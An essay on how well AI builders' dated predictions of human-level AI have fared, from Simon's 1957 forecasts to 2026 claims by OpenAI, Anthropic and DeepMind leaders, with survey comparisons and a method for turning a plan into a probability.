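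Companies can also repeat a test under different conditions until they like the result, which Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call "benchmaxxing". The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five published figures after Astra's launch, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI had a more innocent explanation, which is that settings and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a release. He suggested that companies should say what they changed.

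These are reasons to keep the tasks secret, but outsiders can still publish the rules in advance: which people they will compare the system with, what range of work the tasks will come from, which harness and tools they will allow, how much the system may spend, and what counts as a pass. They can then choose the tasks after the builder hands over the finished system. Goertzel favoured unannounced tasks of this kind in 2011. Even so, a pass would not be conclusive. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, says in Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test, and Wang likewise thinks that each test adds evidence without settling the matter. A failure can be more informative than a pass if ordinary people can learn the task in an afternoon.

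Wang could have accepted such a rule in 2011 without giving up his definition. For example, he could have predicted that by 2021 NARS would learn three out of five unannounced clerical jobs in a month, as fast as newly hired clerks who started on the same day. This would have tested how quickly the system adapts, and a stranger could have checked the result.

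## How builders' own dated predictions have turned out

AI builders have been putting dates on their predictions since 1957, and many of those dates have passed. A missed date alone doesn't show whether the ideas, the schedule or the standard for success was wrong.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. They had recently helped to write one of the first programs that could find proofs in logic, and Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the text, which appeared in a journal in early 1958. In short, the predictions were:

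1. A computer will be the world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing.
2. A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

The reprint cuts off the last prediction after "qualitative statements". This makes the prediction almost trivial, because psychologists were already writing theories in words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording in a book chapter on Simon.

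The chess prediction is the easiest to grade. Three years after the deadline, the best chess program could beat only some gifted amateurs. Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Simon was counting on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search much as a person would, but these turned out to matter less than he had thought. Deep Blue used some heuristics but relied far more on speed, examining about 200 million positions a second.

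The theorem prediction had not come true by 1967 either, and the date it did come true depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Someone who thinks that too minor might choose 2026 instead, for the famous conjectures of that year.

It is unclear when the music prediction came true, if it did, because Simon didn't say which critics had to agree, or how many. He mentioned in the same talk that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting, so a generous grader could have called the prediction nearly true on the day he made it. In psychology, computer models became very influential, but most theories have never taken that form.

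Simon's evidence was thin, and he admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Besides the logic program, he could point to one that distinguished the letters O and A, one that designed small electric motors and one that played a fair game of checkers. But he believed that he and his colleagues now had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve ill-defined problems. Wang made a similar claim in 2011, that no major conceptual problem remained.

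The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at the time to Simon's remark that machines could now think, learn and create, calling it irresponsible to use such words without carefully defining them. Marcus made much the same complaint about Huang in 2026.

Simon still defended his predictions in 1998. When a philosopher wrote to ask for the source of the one about chess, he replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He added that some people never seem to learn, so he may have been partly joking. His defence is fair if he meant only to predict what computers would eventually do, but he had predicted these things would happen "within ten years".

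### Twenty years, a generation, and a quotation in dispute

An even more widely quoted prediction of Simon's is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* cites a 1965 book as the source and gives the deadline as 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, found the sentence in a 1960 text, which would make the deadline 1980. No machine came close to doing so by either date.

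Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work at all. Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because the sentence after the prediction says that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon expected people to keep driving bulldozers because machines would be more useful elsewhere. His prediction was wrong, more because the ideas were inadequate than because the schedule was too short. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, the methods of the 1960s worked only on carefully simplified problems.

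Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. A generation is perhaps 25 or 30 years, which puts the deadline in the 1990s, give or take a few years. By then computers could play chess superbly but couldn't follow a children's story, so the prediction had failed.

Six years earlier Minsky had been more careful. He said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime. On a panel the same year, he offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He set no deadline, so the bet could never be lost, and John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

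Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person* in *Life* magazine, quotes him as saying that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach adds that other researchers thought this was wishful and commonly said it would take fifteen years.

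Minsky denied making the forecast as soon as the article came out, and later called the quotation made up. A denial from someone with a reputation to protect is weak evidence by itself, but Muehlhauser gives other reasons to doubt Darrach. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described watching the robot roll down a corridor and push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything to him. It seems best to leave this forecast off Minsky's record, since the 1967 one is certainly his and failed anyway.

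John McCarthy organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to his former student Hans Moravec, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was telling a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this could take five to 500 years. That range is too wide to plan with, but a builder who believes a necessary idea is still missing can't honestly give a much narrower one.

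### The Fifth Generation, Cyc and a forecast for 2010

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. It is an unusually clear test of builders' predictions because the usual excuses don't apply. The government spent several hundred million dollars on it, and it ran for roughly the planned ten years. The engineers built what they had designed, a series of machines that used many processors to carry out logical inferences in parallel. But the project didn't achieve the easy conversation and common-sense reasoning that the machines were supposed to make possible, because the speed of inference had never been the bottleneck.

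Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful programs and much less about human-level AI. If so, the project missed an easier target than Minsky's.

American companies responded to the Japanese plan by forming a research consortium, where Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. He thought AI programs failed because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that a person who has died stays dead. He planned for his team to write this knowledge by hand, as logical statements, for about ten years. He expected the system to then have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, with little further manual entry.

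Lenat's team entered knowledge into Cyc by hand for decades. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and had found some commercial uses, but it had never learned enough by itself to replace the hand entry. In 1995, an outsider could easily have called this a delay, because the team was still working and the database was still growing. In hindsight, the plan depended on the untested idea that enough hand-written knowledge would enable the system to learn by itself. Wang's plan had a similar weak point in the control mechanism, which he had left for later.

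J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has written about AI and nanotechnology, expected in 2001 that AI would arrive around 2010. In 2011 he publicly acknowledged that it had not and explained why, whereas Simon did not acknowledge in his letter that his own prediction had missed its date.

### Amodei, Musk, Legg and Hassabis

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first prediction was due to come true by September 2025. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

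If he meant Anthropic's code, he was right about the 90% and at most a year late. Nobody has yet shown that the prediction has come true for all the code in the world. The ideas behind the prediction were clearly good enough, but he didn't specify whose code counted. The share of code is also an odd measure of the share of work, since someone still has to decide what the program should do and check that it does it.

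Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted when AI will surpass humans, but he has never specified a test for it. In July 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024, after founding the AI company xAI, he expected AI smarter than the smartest human the following year, or within two years. In January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year, and no later than the next. The first two deadlines have passed without any system that most people would describe this way. Between the last two predictions, the date he thought most likely moved about a year later. Without a test, it is hard to say whether the ideas or the schedule failed, and he could declare success at any time.

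Shane Legg, who proved the limits on prediction described earlier and later co-founded DeepMind, has changed his prediction far less. In answer to Kruel's questionnaire in 2011, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He had settled on roughly 2028 about ten years earlier, largely based on the growth of computing power. In November 2026 he gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, his term for a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can.

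Over fifteen years, Legg has moved from an even chance to a 65% chance, for nearly the same date. That looks impressive beside the other forecasts in this section, but the prediction hasn't come true yet. If minimal AGI arrives in time, the 65% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.12, and if it doesn't, 0.42. Someone will also have to decide whether it has arrived, and after the arguments about Astra, people will certainly disagree, since minimal AGI is a less demanding standard than many have in mind.

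Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that in October the Google DeepMind leader expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026, though other outlets give different earlier figures. The predicted dates moved less than these ranges suggest. Three to five years from January 2026 is 2029 to 2031, and two to three years from October is late 2028 to late 2029. The near end moved by about three months, and most of the change was at the far end.

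Unlike Musk, Hassabis has also proposed a test. A builder would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most physicists alive in 1911 would have failed this test, so a system could fail it and still match an ordinary person at everything else.

Kanchwala also recalls Amodei's forecast at Davos in January 2025. Amodei thought AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028.

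### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of a builder's prediction reaching its deadline. In a livestream in October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). "Intern-level" is vague, but by March 2026, well before the deadline, OpenAI had defined the intern more specifically as a system that handles tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

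On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post then gives figures from inside the company:

- For every day of human work, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents.
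- The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.
- Agents were succeeding more often than in January, at several levels of difficulty.

Researchers were also asking one another for less help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them.

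Most of these figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents and are weak evidence of what the agents achieve. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 days as research output, but Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that they are running time. Ten agents that each spend an hour on the same failed approach add ten hours to the total. The number of experiments is also hard to interpret, because the company had much more computing power than in 2025.

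Success rates come closest to testing the definition, though OpenAI called its measurements preliminary. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' work, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. An AI classifier labelled each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Those cases could easily include more failures than successes, since it is often easier to recognise a working program than to be sure that a confusing session failed.

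Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. This doesn't make the grade wrong, since no outsider could have measured what happens inside the company without its help, and a company that wanted only to look good would not have mentioned the interventions. But the definition leaves much to the grader's judgment. It covers what the system "can" do without setting a success rate, so a system that completes a three-day task one time in five arguably qualifies. It also allows human direction without specifying how much.

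In November OpenAI published a follow-up with the sort of number the announcement had lacked, an estimate of how often agents finish a task with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

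The rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users' bills had reached $23,000 a day.

OpenAI's claim to have met its intern target is reasonable by the definition it published, since an intern needs supervision. If it had promised in 2025 that the intern would complete half of all three-day tasks unaided, it would almost certainly have missed, because a month after the deadline its agents were completing about a third of tasks that take a day or less.

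The target was also less daring than it may have sounded. When Altman spoke, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was GPT-5's, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. There are 13 months from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to September 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach:

2.28 × 2^(13/4) ≈ 22 hours

The faster trend reaches nearly three working days, which matches OpenAI's target of "a few days". Doubling every seven months would reach only about 8 hours, or one working day. Anyone with METR's graph who believed in the faster trend could have named the same target. The success therefore supports the trend, but it is little evidence that OpenAI knew something outsiders did not.

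The March 2028 target is harder to assess by extending a trend. Another 18 months at the faster pace would multiply the length of the tasks by about 23, from three days to about three months of work. But Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's figures show agents doing very little planning, and there is no measured trend for choosing good questions. OpenAI says it is making strong progress. It could still help everyone else by publishing, well before 2028, what the automated researcher must do, how often it must succeed and who outside the company will check.

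### What the successful predictions had in common

A narrow definition makes a prediction easy to grade, but it doesn't make the prediction more likely to come true. It may make it less likely, since a loose definition gives a builder more ways to be right. Simon's chess prediction was narrowly defined and was off by thirty years. OpenAI's intern prediction and Amodei's 90% prediction both count as successes partly because they were loosely worded.

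A short horizon helps a builder more. A company predicting eleven months ahead knows which chips it will have and roughly what it will train on them, and there is little time for a missing idea to delay the work. But Musk's predictions were wrong even though their horizons were also short.

The clearest difference between these predictions is whether the builder was extending a trend people had already measured. By 2025, AI was writing a growing share of code, and the length of tasks it could complete was increasing at a known rate. Simon had a handful of programs that each did one thing, and Lenat had no measurements of a system teaching itself to read, because none existed. Musk had many trends to choose from, but none measured whether AI was smarter than the smartest human.

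This pattern rests on about a dozen cases. The recent successes all combined short horizons, existing trends and forgiving definitions, so it is unclear which of these mattered most. Legg's forecast helps separate the first two, because he started from a trend but looked more than fifteen years ahead. By the end of 2027 there will be some evidence of whether a trend-based forecast can work over that long a horizon.

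### The forecasts nobody quotes

The famous failed forecasts are also unrepresentative, because people repeat the funny ones. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications made no prediction about human-level AI, and he suspects that sceptics in the field had less reason to write one down.

Some builders' predictions were accurate. In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 workshop, expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was right: such networks stayed on the margins until the mid-1980s. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who later became a main funder of computer research, predicted in 1960 that people and computers would soon work in close partnership, with people setting the goals and machines doing the routine work. He thought this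 might last 15 years before machines could think alone, but added that it might be "10 or 500". The partnership has lasted much longer than 15 years, and OpenAI's description of its own researchers in 2026 is close to what he predicted.

Builders can also be too cautious, as Wright and Fermi were. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its own model proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The prediction was off by more than a year, but lists of embarrassing AI forecasts will probably never include it.

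Picking only successes would be just as misleading. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls meeting people who bet their careers on AI about a decade ago, when he thought it a bad bet. Several of them, including Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, went on to shape the field. A reader's notes on the essay, also called *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, add that three well-known forecasters came closer to the truth than the consensus did and mostly erred by expecting too little. These examples are a useful corrective to the stories about Simon and Minsky, but Matthews remembers these people because their bet paid off. The researchers who staked their careers on Cyc or the Fifth Generation were just as sincere. A fair comparison would collect every dated prediction from a fixed source, such as all the talks at one conference, before checking how any of them turned out.

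## Whether builders forecast better than outsiders

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who worked for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature for AI predictions made since 1950, famous or not, and found 257. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) took the 95 that gave a date for an AI with roughly human abilities and compared the experts' dates with everyone else's.

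Armstrong first turned each prediction into a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Phrases such as "within thirty years" took more judgment because they could mean either a range or a deadline.

The experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34% of the predictions labelled "expert" (21 of 62) and 39% of the rest (13 of 33). One cynical explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the rumour that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected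 death.

A mistake in reading a spreadsheet led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Their conclusion is therefore not a reason to distrust a builder's predicted date.

### The misread column

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains what went wrong. The data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, so Armstrong and Sotala apparently used the column for how each person arrived at the prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label seems to have included experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, along with non-experts who relied on someone else's. Experts who argued from a model were counted as non-experts.

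Goertzel and Hutter, the creator of AIXI, counted as non-experts, while Darrach, the journalist who wrote about Shakey for *Life*, counted as an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was an error.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. The tendency to predict AI in a couple of decades was strongest among AGI researchers, the group nearest to builders. They placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists (people who write about the future of technology), 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

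### How much earlier builders' dates are

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, cleaned up the same collection. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its researchers removed duplicates, survey averages and predictions that weren't about general AI, and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. That left 65 predictions. For each, they recorded the year from which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for predictions made since 2000:

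| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

These are tiny groups, and the predictions span at least twelve years. Still, Kruel's questionnaire shows the same difference between people who answered the same questions, with a median of 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers. (The two results overlap, because the collection includes some of Kruel's answers.)

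There is also a survey of builders alone. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 people who attended a 2009 conference on AGI. Goertzel was therefore helping to survey his own colleagues, a year or two before he questioned Wang. The summary in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates by which they expected an AI to pass the Turing test:

- 10% chance: 2020
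- 50% chance: 2040
- 90% chance: 2075

The outer dates are 55 years apart, which suggests that builders as a group were much less sure than Wang's single figure of ten years implied. Wang's date of 2021 was also early by their standards. The builders may have been too cautious about the Turing test, since many people think language models passed it long before 2040.

Baum and his co-authors also asked the attendees how an extra $100 billion in funding (or, because of a typo, sometimes $1 billion) would change their forecasts. The attendees moved their dates by only a few years. Goertzel's view that his forecasts depended on money could still be consistent with this result, because he was asking for about $10 million a year for one team. Someone could think this would help a great deal while doubting that another $100 billion would.

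Two years later, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat gave a shorter survey to people at the 2011 conference. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of more than 200 registrants answered, and nearly half of those 60 expected AGI before 2030. That forecast could still prove right or wrong, but it looks much more reasonable now than it would have to most AI researchers at the time.

### What self-selection could explain

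Builders may expect AGI sooner than outsiders do because they know more, or because people who already expected it soon were more likely to become builders. Suppose five students know equally little about AI and guess that AGI is 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years away. If the two most optimistic students go to work on it, the median guess among builders is 15 years, compared with 40 for all five students. If AGI arrives after 12 years, the two builders will look like experts, even though they knew no more than the others when they guessed.

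AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection bias probably makes published forecasts too early, by something like decades. It estimates that the bias is at most roughly the gap between different groups' forecasts, which is about two decades for AGI researchers and other AI researchers. That gap could also reflect differences in expertise, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

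A similar selection effect influences which predictions people hear about. AI Impacts (2015) gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may not, so a researcher who collects predictions from the books may find only early dates.

Surveys reduce the selection bias in public predictions because they also reach people who had no plans to announce one. Survey dates tend to be about ten years later than those in public statements from similar groups. Among AGI researchers the difference was smaller, with a median of 2033 in public statements, 2040 in the 2009 survey and 2031 in Kruel's questionnaire. These builders seem to have mostly believed what they said in public. Few of them had much to sell in those years, so this is weak evidence about the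 heads of today's AI companies.

### The large surveys

Surveys of AI researchers in general cover many more people, though most aren't trying to build an AGI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Grace's project has since surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a much larger shift than the 13 years for machines that beat people at every task.

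An estimate that moves 48 years in one year is hard to trust. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is evidence against a sudden influx of optimists having caused the change. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, considers several explanations for the large gap between answers to the two questions but finds none satisfactory. It suggests that most AI researchers don't have clear and consistent predictions about AI.

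The same kind of researcher did much better on smaller, nearer questions. The 2016 survey asked when AI would reach particular milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts that could be graded and found that six of the median dates were too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence ranges. They expected AI to have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. Some of these forecasts looked about seven years ahead, further than most of the recent successes.

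But the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were badly wrong about mathematics. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and in the same month its results came out.

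In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala had used another problem on that list, the Riemann hypothesis, to show why some forecasts are so hard to make. They distinguished "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. People can often predict grind fairly well, but Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone could estimate when somebody would prove the hypothesis, and mathematicians rarely tried. The AI researchers in the survey were asked for this kind of date anyway, and most gave one that was far too late, perhaps because they were picturing how long people take to have the necessary ideas.

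Almost nobody else did better. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

Todd's article is the broadest recent attempt to compare builders with outsiders. In October 2026 he checked 18 months of AI forecasts by several groups and himself. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked quite well.

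Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the expert panel whose definition of AGI was so demanding. Todd joined it in August 2025. These are some of the results he gives:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
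| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd underestimated progress on the two tests even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

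Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts for the tests were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also misjudged how scores grow. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, but people can easily make the mistake of adding two points and expecting 12%.

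Todd is assessing his own record, and he argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has some reason to favor the conclusion that people were too cautious. The figures in the table are easy to check, though. The comparison with company leaders is less exact, because panel members answer the questions they are given, while a chief executive can choose what to predict and how vaguely to word it. For instance, whether Amodei's forecast about code was accurate depends on whose code is counted.

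### Why company leaders came closest

Company leaders see models months before the public does. This should help them most with forecasts a year or so ahead, and that is where they did well.

Employees seem to share their leaders' optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today.

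If so, they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The staff may have learned this from experience, because 59% of them said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. But Anthropic's employees chose to join an AI company, many presumably because they already expected a lot from AI, and they stand to gain if it succeeds. One would expect a figure of 91% from well-informed people, from self-selected enthusiasts, or from people who are both. Until 2030, we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

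It is just as hard to rule out that commercial interest shaped the leaders' forecasts, even though those forecasts were nearly right. Suppose a chief executive privately expects an advance in 18 months but tells investors to expect it in nine. If progress is then twice as fast as the executive expected, the advance will arrive after nine months, and outsiders could mistake the exaggeration for insight.

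A period of unusually fast progress is a poor test of forecasters. Someone who always says "soon" will do well in 2025 and 2026 but would have done terribly in 1965. Five correct forecasts about test scores, time horizons and revenue are closer to one success than to five, because all three rose for largely the same reason. A slow year would be more informative, since a builder with real knowledge would predict the slowdown and a permanent optimist would miss badly.

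Outsiders can also learn to forecast this kind of progress. Todd, who was not running a laboratory, says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Builders' apparent advantage may have come partly from their willingness to believe the published trend.

### Why next year's test scores say little about AGI

Forecasting skill can transfer poorly from one subject to another. Superforecasters earned their excellent records mainly on world events, then did worse than AI experts at forecasting AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters' median forecast was a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. According to the article, nobody had tested superforecasters over such long periods.

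Company leaders' AGI forecasts also call for caution. Leaders have shown some skill at predicting what AI will do within a year or two, but predicting when AGI will arrive is a different task. Armstrong and Sotala's paper reviews research showing that experts judge best when a task repeats, when it divides into smaller parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. Predicting next year's FrontierMath score meets those conditions fairly well, but predicting AGI's arrival many years ahead does not.

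No one has a record of successful predictions either. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, 15 of the predictions in the collection had already failed and none had come true. They found it worrying that the failed predictions looked so much like the current ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that part of this likeness means little, because the failures are not a fair sample of old predictions. A forecast from 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 22 years ahead. But when AI Impacts compared all the predictions from before 2000 with all the later ones, those also looked fairly similar.

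A forecaster can also predict a test score correctly but misjudge what it shows about a model's ability. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to rise a lot, but he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. AI did solve one, so his forecast has a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. By contrast, when Epoch AI tried models on its own work, those with excellent test scores unexpectedly fell short of an ordinary employee's standard. So even someone who could predict every test score for the next two years could still overestimate or underestimate how close those scores put a model to human-level ability.

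Todd's rule for company leaders leaves a wide range. It turns a forecast of six months into six to eighteen, which means multiplying it by one to three. In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. Under Todd's rule, that becomes two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. This assumes that a rule based on 18 months of forecasts also works for much longer ones.

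## How a builder can turn a plan into a probability

Todd's rule stretches a leader's date into a range of years, but it doesn't give the probability that the system will arrive within that range. A builder can estimate one by putting a number on each of the three claims inside the date and multiplying:

P(date holds) = P(no needed idea is missing) × P(finished on time, if none is missing) × P(passes the agreed test, if both of those hold)

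With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Together, the three probabilities give the date only a one in ten chance, though none of them is very low on its own. To claim 70%, a builder needs about 89% on each factor, since 0.89³ ≈ 0.70. Even if Wang was right that no major conceptual problem remained, his date would have had only a 20% chance on these numbers.

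The conditions after each "if" matter. A project that lacks an idea will usually be late as well, so a builder who asks "How likely are we to finish on time?" without assuming the idea has been found counts the missing idea twice. Sceptics can make a similar mistake by splitting a plan into ten steps, giving each an 80% chance and concluding that the whole plan has an 11% chance. If the first nine steps have gone well, the tenth often has a much better than 80% chance of success.

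The product also leaves out the chance of succeeding when an idea is missing at the start but somebody finds it early enough for the team to use. A builder who thinks this is likely should add its probability to the total.

Each factor calls for a different experiment:

| Factor | Experiment | Result that would lower the factor |
|---|---|---|
| No needed idea is missing | Tune the unfinished system on problems that need longer and longer chains of reasoning | Every setting fails once the chains get long |
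| Finished on time | Build one planned component and compare the time it took with the estimate | The component takes twice as long as planned |
| Passes the agreed test | Give an early version a trial run of the test, alongside people | It falls far behind the people, or the judges can't agree on a score |

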